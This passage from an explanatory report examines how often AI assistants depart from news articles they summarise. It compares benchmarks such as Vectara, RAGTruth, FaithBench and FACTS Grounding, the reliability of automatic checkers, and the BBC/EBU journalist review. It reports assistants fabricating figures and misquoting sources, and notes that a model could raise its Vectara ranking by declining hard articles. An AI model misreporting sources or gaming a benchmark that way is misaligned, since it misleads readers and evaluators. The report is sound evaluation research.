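The rates of over 70% therefore come from programs that had learned to imitate BBC opening sentences without having the facts in them. They are a poor guide to how often a current assistant departs from an article it has in full.

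### Cannabis plants worth £100,000

General-purpose chatbots, which can summarise articles without special training on one outlet's work, also add material that isn't in the source. In 2023 Vectara, a company that sells AI search tools to businesses, began ranking chatbots by how often their summaries did this. Metz reported the first results for *The New York Times* in *Chatbots may ‘hallucinate’ more often than many realise*. Rates ranged from about 3% for OpenAI's models to 27% for Google's Palm chat.

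One of Palm's failures shows why such additions are hard to classify. The passage, from a news article, reported that the plants were found during a search of a warehouse near Ashbourne. Police described "an elaborate grow house" and arrested a man in his late 40s. Palm's summary added that these were "cannabis plants worth an estimated £100,000".

Most readers would also guess cannabis, because police don't normally raid a warehouse and arrest someone over legal plants, and "grow house" usually refers to cannabis. As Metz points out, the guess could still be wrong. An annotator could reasonably call the word supported under the PASCAL rule, but would probably call it unsupported under the stricter AIS instructions. The £100,000 figure is unsupported under any of the definitions because nothing in the passage suggests a value.

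Neither label shows whether the claim is true. The passage starts with "The plants", which suggests that an earlier sentence had introduced them. As with the XSum articles, the full report may have identified the plants and even given their value. Palm could then have stated both facts correctly, although neither was in the passage it was given.

### Whether true additions count as failures

Four tests now in use would treat Palm's summary differently. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark unsupported words in nearly 18,000 responses from six models. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) had people label summaries that automatic checkers disagreed about. Vectara still runs its leaderboard, with new articles and stricter instructions. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, which covers long answers based on a supplied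 document.

| Test | What the model receives | What fails | A true addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | A news article, a question with three passages, or data about a restaurant or bar | Any response with unsupported words | Fails, with a tag for "possibly true" |
| FaithBench | A short passage, news or otherwise | Depends on which labels the user counts | Gets its own label, "benign" |
| Vectara, current version | An article from one of ten fields, including politics, sport and business | A summary that the checker scores below 0.5 out of 1 | Fails if the checker detects it |
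| FACTS Grounding | A request and a document of up to about 24,000 words | An answer that ignores the request or isn't fully grounded in the document | Fails |

RAGTruth is the most useful of the four for news because it reports news summaries separately. Its 943 news articles came partly from the CNN and *Daily Mail* collection and partly from recent stories on a news platform. Annotators found unsupported material in 30% of the summaries overall. The rate was 6% for GPT-3.5, 8% for GPT-4 and 65% for the small open model Mistral 7B. These models date from 2023, but RAGTruth is still in use, for instance in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

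Niu and colleagues sort failures into conflicts with the source and "baseless" additions, and divide each group into evident and subtle cases. In one evident conflict, the article reported that most of 500 injured people had reached Kathmandu by road, but the summary said a team had airlifted them. Subtle additions include details the model has inferred, so "cannabis" would probably count as a subtle addition and the £100,000 as an evident one. Additions were more common than conflicts.

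Niu and colleagues count an addition as a failure even if it may be true, because a model's knowledge may be out of date and developers usually tell such systems to keep to their sources. They tag these additions so that others can apply a different rule. The tag covers 8% of the passages marked as failures in news summaries and 29% of those in answers to questions. The questions were about everyday life, where a model's general knowledge is often right. That knowledge helps less with a news story, where an addition might be the name of a local police officer. A news assistant also answers questions, but about events like those in the summaries, so the 8% figure may be the better guide.

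The 8% is a rough figure, because Niu and colleagues mean only that these additions may be true. But it is much closer to Maynez and colleagues' finding than to the half that Cao and colleagues reported, so most of what a model adds to a news summary is probably wrong.

FaithBench makes it possible to see how much the treatment of true additions affects a ranking. Bao and colleagues call an addition *benign* if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it. They call it *questionable* if people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination at all. Everything else is *unwanted*. Each summary takes the worst label that any part of it received. For three of the ten models, the percentages of summaries that fail are:

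| | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 53% | 67% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% | 53% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 61% | 83% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third place out of ten when only unwanted additions count, but drops to seventh when benign ones count too. An editor who wants nothing beyond the article would therefore choose a different model from a user who wants helpful background. The rates are far above normal because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose 75 difficult passages. Their annotators also agreed less when "benign" was an option, so the right-hand column, which includes benign additions, depends more on who did the labelling.

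A strict reader of Palm's summary would label "cannabis" questionable, and a relaxed one would label it benign. The £100,000 figure would be unwanted unless someone could show that it was true.

Vectara's current instructions remove most of this ambiguity. The company tells each model to use only the passage and adds, "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Under that rule, a summary that says "cannabis" fails even if the plants were cannabis. The rule makes the test clear but stricter than ordinary reading, since a journalist summarising the Ashbourne passage for a colleague would probably say "cannabis".

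Unlike the other tests, FACTS Grounding requires answers to do what the user asked, because a model could otherwise avoid unsupported claims by saying almost nothing. The judges, which are language models, first disqualify answers that fail this requirement, then check the rest against the document. FACTS Grounding is not a news test. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) lists the subjects of FACTS Grounding's 1,719 examples as medicine, law, technology, finance and retail.

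### Results for models from 2025 and 2026

Vectara replaced its articles in late 2025 because the best models had similar scores on the old ones. The old set held 1,000 short documents, mostly CNN and *Daily Mail* stories, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 24,000 words, and about half are difficult texts such as technical manuals.

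In the first results from the new set, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had 13.6%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were also above 10%. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 10.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 10.6%, according to Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026). Vectara doesn't score every model promptly, and in May 2026 CodingFleet (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the models it had not yet scored.

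These figures do not show that chatbots have become less faithful since 2023, when OpenAI's models scored 3%, because the articles are now longer and harder and the instructions are different. Vectara found higher rates for longer articles. RAGTruth's news summaries follow the same pattern, averaging 0.29 unsupported passages per summary for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third.

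The leaderboard calls for some caution because Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate, so a model can improve its position by declining hard articles, though the company publishes the share of articles that each model summarised. Vectara also sells the scoring program and another that corrects hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a second ranking that Vectara's researchers have since built, which gives its checker errors that people marked in other models' responses to the same source.

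It is less clear why large, capable models do worse than a small one on the Vectara test. They may be more inclined to draw inferences and add background, which users often want but Vectara forbids. They may also write longer summaries, which would give them more chances to fail. The overall rates don't show which explanation is right, because a summary counts as one failure whether it contains a harmless inference or an invented sum of money.

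FACTS Grounding is now part of a larger set of tests that also measures factual accuracy. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on grounding (with new judges), on questions answered from memory, on questions answered with a search tool, and on images, which are less relevant here. Because the same models took all the tests, the results show whether models that are more faithful to a document also answer factual questions more accurately.

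| | Grounded in the document | Correct from memory | Correct with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% |

Models with better factual accuracy are often no better at grounding, which means keeping to a given document. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored less than half as high as Gemini 3 Pro on the memory questions but was as good at grounding. OpenAI's o3 scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Flash on the memory questions but did far worse on grounding, although some of its failures may be answers that didn't fulfil the request. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy rose by 13 points from memory and 20 points with search, while grounding fell by 5 points, more than the margin of error. A developer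 who tracked only factual accuracy would have missed the decline.

Different models still led different tests in March 2026. GPT-5.2 scored highest on grounding, at 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led on memory and search, according to the newsletter writer Doroshenko. The grounding score isn't comparable with Gemini 2.0 Flash's 83.6% on the original grounding test, because Google has changed the judges.

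A FACTS score can't substitute for a Vectara score. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31% of the FACTS grounding examples and on 13.6% of Vectara's articles. FACTS requires long answers, and one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. Vectara limits summaries to a fifth of the article's length and doesn't check whether they answer a question. Neither percentage predicts how often a particular news assistant will depart from its article.

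### Missing from these tests: search, choice of article and new events

In all of these tests, the researcher finds a page and gives the model its text, which a news assistant would have to do itself. Copilot's outdated NATO figure would have passed, because the tests don't penalise a model for repeating an old article it was given.

These tests also can't detect a mix-up between outlets, such as Gemini's between Radio France and *The Telegraph*, because the model has only one article. They don't show what an assistant does when a paywall hides most of a report, since the model normally has the whole text that the evaluator will use.

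The age of the articles also matters. XSum stops in 2017, and the CNN and *Daily Mail* collection is older than any of the chatbots tested on it. A model's training data may cover these events and what followed them, which makes its additions more likely to be true. With today's news, the training data ends before the events, as when ChatGPT named Francis as pope after his death. Models failed slightly less often on RAGTruth's recent articles than on its older ones (28% against 31%), but the recent articles were little more than half as long. Niu and colleagues suggest that the shorter length may explain this, so the comparison doesn't show how models handle events missing from their training data.

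Ordinary use of an assistant also differs from Vectara's test. Someone who asks what happened at Ashbourne doesn't tell the assistant to ignore everything it knows, and may find it helpful to learn that a grow house is usually for cannabis. The company behind the product may have given the assistant that instruction, or the opposite one, without the user seeing it. For the same article, a model's rate could therefore be higher or lower under Vectara's rules than in a news product.

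## How well automatic checkers agree with human readers

Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding use automatic checkers for scoring. Anyone tracking a news assistant from week to week will also need one, because comparing claims with articles by hand is slow. The scores are only useful if the checker mostly agrees with careful readers, or if evaluators know how it errs.

### Four kinds of checker

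An *entailment classifier* takes a passage and a claim together and returns the probabilities that the passage entails the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. It learns from many pairs that people have labelled. Some classifiers accept only a few hundred words, so the evaluator splits a long article into chunks and keeps the claim's best score across them. A claim that combines a fact from the first paragraph with one from the last may then fail. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) ran the same checker on long documents with and without chunking, and it passed claims 6% less often with chunking.

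A *question-and-answer* checker such as QAFactEval turns the claim into questions, for example "How many councillors voted to close the pool?" It then answers them from the article and compares the answers with the claim. A mismatch shows where the error is, but the checker misses anything its questions don't cover.

Other checkers are small language models trained for this one job. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, trained theirs partly on artificial examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, and then a document containing all the sentences. Leaving out one sentence gave a similar document that no longer supported the claim. They also removed sentences one at a time from real documents. They used about 14,000 such examples, plus 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset, to train the model to check every fact in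 a claim. Checking 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

The last kind of checker is a general *language model used as a judge*. The evaluator gives it the article, the claim and an instruction, and it writes a verdict, often with reasons. In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

### One claim through two checkers

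Tang and colleagues give an example from a news interview. The interviewer, Lin, says airlines will blame weather and labour problems and call them outside their control. Her guest, Trippler, replies that he believes "those are in their control", then adds, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together". A language model wrote in its summary that some airlines consider both factors beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The summary is wrong about the weather, on which Trippler agrees with the airlines.

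An entailment classifier scores the whole summary sentence against the exchange. Suppose it returns 0.62 for entailment, 0.30 for neutral and 0.08 for contradiction (invented figures). The sentence passes at the usual threshold of 0.5. That mistake would be understandable, since most of the sentence is right and Trippler's first remark seems to confirm the rest. If the evaluator splits the sentence into four claims, the one about experts and the weather gets its own score and is more likely to fail.

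A language-model judge given the same text might write that Lin's remark supports the airlines' position, that Trippler disputes it for labour but accepts it for weather, and that the sentence is therefore unsupported. An editor can check this reasoning against the interview, but the judge may not have reached its verdict that way, and it could still make the same mistake as the classifier.

### Scores on LLM-AggreFact

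Tang and colleagues also assembled LLM-AggreFact, the collection researchers most often use to compare checkers. It originally held ten datasets of documents and claims with human labels, and RAGTruth later became the eleventh. Its test set now has 29,320 claims. Three of the datasets contain only news material: AggreFact-CNN (summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles), AggreFact-XSum (one-sentence summaries of BBC articles) and TofuEval-MediaSum (summaries of news interviews).

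The benchmark uses balanced accuracy. Call the share of unsupported claims that a checker flags its *sensitivity*, and the share of supported claims that it passes its *specificity*. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}}{2}.$$

A program that passes every summary scores 50% on balanced accuracy. Its ordinary accuracy on AggreFact-CNN would be 90%, because 501 of the 558 summaries are labeled "supported".

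The 2026 results below come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026). The averages leave out RAGTruth so that both years cover the same ten datasets.

| Checker | Kind | Average of ten | CNN and *Daily Mail* | XSum | News interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-NLI-Mixed (tested 2024) | Entailment | 61.0% | 54.6% | 52.3% | 59.1% |
| QAFactEval (tested 2024) | Questions | 66.5% | 54.3% | 62.1% | 61.3% |
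| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters (2024) | Small, trained | 74.7% | 69.9% | 74.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4 (tested 2024) | Judge | 75.3% | 66.7% | 76.5% | 71.4% |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | Decision model | 78.4% | 67.6% | 78.6% | 73.3% |
| GauntletScore (2026) | Three models combined | 78.7% | 76.5% | 75.0% | 74.7% |

The best average rose by only about three points between 2024 and 2026, even though language models improved greatly, but good checkers became smaller. Across all eleven datasets, *ThinknCheck* (2026) reports 78.1% for a one-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning, against 77.4% for a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Qwen3-32B, an open general-purpose model, reached 77.6% in *HalluGuard* (2025).

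GauntletScore does best on the CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, where each item is a whole summary, often right except for one detail. It checks each sentence separately and counts a contradiction only if two of its three models agree. It caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of those models alone caught 21. The 95% interval is wide, from 69.8% to 83.0%, because there were so few unsupported summaries. Hobbs and Hinson also own the company that sells GauntletScore. Their result still fits the airline example, in which a mostly correct sentence contained one wrong claim. Tang and colleagues found little benefit from splitting the text, but most of their datasets already consisted of single sentences.

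Checkers with similar scores can flag different claims. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo with the larger MiniCheck, whose average scores were about a point apart. On five of 14 datasets, the two agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. Checkers with similar scores can also err in opposite directions. On the news interviews, five checkers had balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%, but GPT-4 Turbo understated the share of unsupported claims by as much as 12.9 points, while two versions of MiniCheck overstated it. When Godbole and Jia instead counted summaries with at least one unsupported claim, GPT-4 Turbo understated the share by as much as 29.8 points.

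### How far human readers agree

These scores treat the human label as correct, although readers disagree too. Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two readers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The adjustment matters when most claims are supported. If two readers each call 10% of claims unsupported, they will agree on 82% by chance, so 90% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44.

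*Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) reports a kappa of about 0.73 on whether a summary sentence is too ambiguous to judge. Agreement was somewhat higher, at 0.81, in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026), where two people judged whether 300 short answers were factually correct. They could look facts up, which helps in judging truth but doesn't settle whether an article implies something. After reviewing disagreements about support, *VeriTrail* (2025) attributed some to carelessness and others to reasonable differences in interpretation.

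In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) estimated how often benchmark labels are wrong or debatable. They took 1,749 examples, mostly from LLM-AggreFact, and used language models to pick out 344 whose labels looked doubtful. Two annotators examined each of these and initially agreed on 52.4%. After a second round, the researchers classed 159 examples as ambiguous and 117 as mislabelled, together about 16% of the 1,749. In the AggreFact-CNN sample, the number of summaries labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21. A checker may therefore have been right about some of the AggreFact-CNN summaries that the table counts as misses.

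Cleaning the labels moved MiniCheck from second to fifth of nine models and OpenAI's o1 from third to second. But the procedure favours language models, because people reviewed only examples where a model's answer differed from the label and other models rated its reasons as convincing. If the models and the original annotators made the same mistake, nobody reviewed it. The 16% is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the method itself probably accounts for part of the improvement in the models' scores.

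### Errors that matter in news

A changed quotation or a missing "not" is hard to catch because nearly every other word still matches the article. Godbole and Jia sorted claims by how many of their two-word sequences appeared in the source. Among the claims most similar to the source in summaries and long answers, checkers caught only about half of the unsupported ones. A minister's promise that "we will not raise taxes" would fall into this group if it lost its "not", as would the Radio France quotation that Gemini added words to. The same checkers wrongly flagged many heavily paraphrased claims that the source supported. LLM-AggreFact's labels don't record the type of error, so its scores can't show how often a checker misses a changed quotation or negation.

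Summaries also attach facts to the wrong person. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article that says José Aldo will defend his title for the eighth time against Conor McGregor, and a summary that says the eighth defence is McGregor's. The paper's test set, VeriGray, takes its articles from FaithBench and includes summaries by newer models. GPT-5 caught 71% of the unsupported sentences, with a balanced accuracy of 82.5%. The larger MiniCheck caught 26%, and its balanced accuracy of 60.8% was far below its LLM-AggreFact average, though ordinary news summaries should be easier to check than FaithBench's.

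GauntletScore's number-matching rule rejected 107 supported claims and caught only 29 unsupported ones. Reporters and summarisers round figures, and Seo and colleagues found that readers can reasonably disagree about whether "1000" matches "1000.3".

A summary can be hard to check when it is unclear which event a date refers to. One VeriGray article reports that pollution fears provoked a backlash in 2007 and led a local government to relocate a chemical plant. A summary says the plant moved "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". This is correct if 2007 refers to the protests, but the article doesn't support it as the date of the move.

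Some disputed inferences are less plausible. Turkey said that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changed this to Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators all called the change an unwanted hallucination, whereas Ding, Luo and colleagues called it ambiguous because of the word "its". The first label seems better, since few readers would think Turkey was warning a jet to leave Syrian airspace.

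### When the judge's own knowledge counts as support

A language-model judge may pass a claim because it is true, even though the article doesn't contain it. Its score then measures something closer to factual error than to divergence from the article.

VeriGray has a separate label for sentences that follow from the article only with outside knowledge, which made up about 9% of sentences. For example, one article mentions the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary dates the shortlist to 2014. Another says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won a sixth green jacket, and a summary credits him with six Masters titles. The judges were given the label's definition but seldom used it, and mostly classed these sentences as supported. An evaluator who relied on them would undercount claims that can't be verified from the article alone, especially true ones.

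An automatic judge's verdicts on faithfulness depend on the model and the wording of the instruction. Valjakka and colleagues gave judges short reference answers together with longer answers from other models. Human annotators had marked 147 of one model's 300 answers as factually correct. When told to check faithfulness to the reference, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of these 147 answers, while Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28. When asked about factual correctness, GPT-5.4 flagged only 40 and Claude 24. Claude flagged similar numbers under both instructions, as if it had been asked about truth each time. GPT-5.4 may have been right to be strict, because almost any elaboration goes beyond a reference of a few words. The human labels recorded only factual correctness, so they can't show which judge measured faithfulness better.

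An entailment classifier in the same study flagged nearly every answer that added something. It can't distinguish true additions from false ones, which is a flaw for fact-checking but desirable for measuring how far an answer departs from its source.

Another way to test a judge is to remove the evidence. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to label claims and cite the sentences they relied on, then deleted those sentences and asked again. On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after one deletion and 22% after four, when it should have answered that the evidence was insufficient. Other sentences may still have supported some claims after the first deletion, but that explanation becomes less likely with each round. Judges can evidently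 learn to rely on the source. After Deng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples with and without the evidence, it kept less than 1% of its accuracy after the first deletion, and its accuracy with the full evidence rose from 83% to 96%.

Training knowledge can also make a judge reject claims that the source supports. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade by the reference. When the replacement was a random answer of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges had almost no trouble when the replacement matched the answer they would have given, so the cause was probably the conflict with their training rather than the unusual task.

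Both problems apply to news. A judge trained before May 2025 might reject the statement that Leo XIV is pope, even when given the article. A judge might also accept background facts that the article lacks, such as a politician's title or the year a swimming pool opened. When measuring a judge's errors, evaluators can test for this by including examples of true claims that are absent from the article.

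### Correcting a measured rate

If evaluators know how often a checker errs, they can estimate the true rate from the flagged rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let $\pi$ be the true share of unsupported claims, $p$ the share flagged, $s_e$ the sensitivity and $s_p$ the specificity. The flags consist of unsupported claims that the checker caught and supported claims that it flagged by mistake:

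$$p=s_e\,\pi+(1-s_p)(1-\pi).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{p+s_p-1}{s_e+s_p-1}.$$

Suppose a checker flags 200 of 1,000 claims as unsupported, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected rate of unsupported claims is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1/0.7, or about 14%, which is about 143 claims. The checker catches about 114 of them, and its other 86 flags are mistakes.

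The 14% is uncertain because evaluators estimate the two error rates from a limited number of hand-labelled claims. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the confidence interval. If people labelled 100 supported and 100 unsupported claims, the 95% interval in this example would run from about 5% to 22%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so labelling 1,000 supported claims instead of 100 would narrow the interval to about 10% to 19%.

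The checker's error rates must also come from material similar to what it is checking. GauntletScore's sensitivity and specificity were 0.91 and 0.85 on RAGTruth but 0.58 and 0.95 on AggreFact-CNN. Correcting a flagged rate of 20% for these errors gives 6% with the first pair and 28% with the second. Neither pair would necessarily suit a news assistant's claims, because RAGTruth mixes news with other texts and consists of single sentences, while AggreFact-CNN uses whole summaries.

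Godbole and Jia found that the correction can make estimates worse. They measured a checker's error rates on one model's output and used them to correct the estimates for five others. For CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries, the average error in the estimated rate rose from 3.9 points without correction to 15.3 with it. The worst results came from calibrating on GPT-3.5, which made so few unsupported claims that the sensitivity estimate was little better than a guess. Adjusting the checker's threshold until the rate it flagged matched the human rate gave an average error of 1.9 points.

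The formula can also give impossible or unstable results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a specificity of 0.968 and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the flagged rate was below 3.2%, because the formula would have given a negative number. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the denominator is close to zero and small errors become huge. It also considers an alternative that starts from the human-labelled rate and adjusts it by the difference between the checker's flagged rates on the full set and on the labelled sample. A low flagged rate from an insensitive judge is weak evidence that faults are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found about a fifth of the known types of fault in an AI system for transactions, and in one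 case flagged nothing.

### One AI grading another

Critics of these methods object that the judge may have been trained on much the same text as the assistant, and may even come from the same company. If both models learned the same false claim, the judge will pass it when the assistant repeats it, so their agreement is not evidence that the article supports the claim. According to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025), language-model evaluators also tend to treat a text as faithful by default.

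A hand-labelled sample reveals an automatic checker's errors, including those it shares with the assistant, but a sample from one assistant may not describe the checker's errors on another. Comparisons between assistants therefore need labelled claims from each. On datasets with six systems, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of systems, either reporting a significant difference that the human labels did not show or missing one that they did. It never reversed a significant difference, so large gaps between assistants are safer to report than small ones.

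Checkers can also save human readers work without replacing them. Two of GauntletScore's component models confidently agreed that a claim was supported for 20% of claims, and they were right 98.7% of the time. Editors could check only a small sample of those claims and spend their time on the others. Quotations should be an exception, because the models could easily miss a single altered word, which an ordinary text search of the article for the quoted words would catch.

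## Journalists' reviews of deployed assistants

Journalists who know a story can often tell whether an assistant picked a sensible page and whether that page is still correct, which an automatic checker can't do with only one article. In 2025 the BBC and the EBU organised one of the largest reviews of assistants by journalists, which produced the NATO, fentanyl and Bardella cases.

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?" and "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" The Finnish broadcaster Yle ran the set in both Finnish and Swedish, which brought the number of possible answers to 2,760. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 of these, plus 353 answers to local questions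 that some broadcasters added. The main rates are based on the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own work, for example "Use NPR sources where possible". Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks while they collected answers. The journalists weren't told which assistant had written each answer, and they judged each answer by the facts as they stood on the day it was written.

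### Two questions, one of them mixed

The accuracy question was "How factually accurate is this response?" The sourcing question was "Are the claims in the response supported by the sources the assistant provides?" For each, the journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

The accuracy question is literally about whether a claim is true, and the sourcing question is about whether its source supports it. Journalists also recorded misreported articles as inaccuracies, because a follow-up to the accuracy question asked whether any significant inaccuracy involved "inaccurate reproduction" of the broadcaster's own content where the answer cited it. In one case, the BBC asked ChatGPT about Peter Sullivan, a British man whose murder conviction a court quashed after he had spent more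 than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT said that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was under way. The claim is false and also contradicts its source, so readers can't tell from an accuracy rating which fault the journalist had in mind.

The follow-up partly separates misreporting of a source from other inaccuracies. According to the EBU's appendix, 464 answers had a significant issue on the accuracy question. For 288 of them (62%), the journalist said at least one inaccuracy involved misreporting the broadcaster's own content. The other 176 probably include accurate repetitions of outdated articles, errors from training data, and misreadings of other outlets' pages, which the follow-up didn't cover.

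The 464 answers are 17% of the total. The published accuracy figure is 20% because it also includes answers with seriously inaccurate quotations.

Among answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% misrepresented it through a significant inaccuracy or a bad quotation. Of the study's figures, this comes closest to measuring departure from a known source. But it counts whole answers rather than the share of claims that diverge, and it leaves out minor distortions and true statements that the source doesn't contain.

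A true claim can also misrepresent an article. ChatGPT told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary. The EBU lists this as a misrepresentation because the SRF article ChatGPT cited said the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary. But the claim was true, since the European Parliament had voted in 2018 to begin proceedings against Hungary over this issue. The EU could be reluctant to criticise Hungary and still do so several times, but a reader who followed the link would find an article with the opposite emphasis.

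### The toolkit's finer categories

The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* sorts the journalists' examples into 38 kinds of failure. Three of them separate what the accuracy question combines:

- *Fabricated facts* (1.1) are false claims that the assistant appears to have invented instead of taking them from a cited source.
- *Lack of fidelity to sources* (1.2) means that the answer misreports information it attributes to a cited source.
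- *Source does not contain or support claim* (6.9) applies when the cited page doesn't back up the claim, whether or not the claim is true.

In the toolkit, only a fabricated fact has to be false. For example, when SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave precise figures that were in neither of the pages it cited. SRF found it nearly impossible to establish whether they were true. The toolkit puts this answer under 6.9, and that label would still be correct if someone later confirmed every figure.

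The journalists rated answers on the broader questions, and the toolkit gives examples of these categories but no rates. The categories also overlap. ChatGPT's claim about poultry restrictions in Shropshire appears under fabricated facts, although the reviewer also noted that it wasn't in the cited article. The 20% for accuracy therefore can't be divided into invention and misreporting.

### What the 45% contains

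The study's best-known result is that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue of any kind. With minor issues included, the figure is 81%. An answer counted towards the 45% if it failed on any of several criteria:

- sourcing (31% of answers);
- accuracy, including quotations (20%);
- context, meaning that a non-expert would lack information needed to understand the answer (14%);
- separating opinion from fact (6%);
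- adding opinions or slant that a reader could attribute to the broadcaster (6% of the 2,221 answers that referred to its content).

The 45% of answers that failed include the 20% with a significant accuracy issue. The other 25% of answers failed for other reasons, so more than half of the failing answers had no significant accuracy issue. Reporting the result as "45% of AI news answers are false" would therefore be wrong.

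The 31% for sourcing is not the share of answers with unsupported claims, because the EBU also counted an answer as a significant sourcing failure if it had no link to a specific page. Such an answer may be entirely true, but an evaluator can't measure how far it departs from a cited page when there isn't one. Liu and colleagues likewise fail every uncited sentence, although a missing link is weak evidence of whether the assistant misread anything.

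Most of the missing links came from Gemini, which gave none in 42% of its answers, or about 284 of 675. Counting Gemini's missing links separately could lower the overall share of answers with significant sourcing faults from 31% to as little as 21%, and the share with any significant fault from 45% to as little as 34%. Some of those answers probably had other significant faults, which would make the reductions smaller.

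Gemini also accounts for 483 of the 848 significant sourcing failures. Without it, the sourcing rate for the other three assistants is 18%, and about 34% of their answers have a significant issue of any kind. The following rates for significant issues come from the EBU's published percentages and appendix counts:

| | Any issue | Sourcing | Accuracy question alone | Context | Quotations (answers containing them) |
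|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result, at 76%, but the lowest rate of significant issues on the accuracy question. Its lead on accuracy is fragile, because about half of its answers had at least a minor inaccuracy, much the same as ChatGPT's. Even so, using the overall result to measure factual error would rank the assistants wrongly.

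Copilot and ChatGPT have almost the same overall rate of problems, but for different reasons. Copilot gave the shortest answers and often left out context, while ChatGPT had more trouble with sources.

The context rating also catches some distortions that a check of individual claims can miss. ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. The cited source contained both numbers, but researchers had enough information to study only 29 of the 219 events, and they found that climate change had intensified 25 of those. ChatGPT's version implies a share of 11%, but the share among the events studied was 86%. An entailment classifier might pass the claim because climate change did intensify 25 of the recorded events. The claim should fail under the AIS instructions, which reject outputs that omit important context.

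The overall rate also depends on which questions an evaluator asks. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Including more questions like the World Cup one would have lowered the overall rate for the same assistants.

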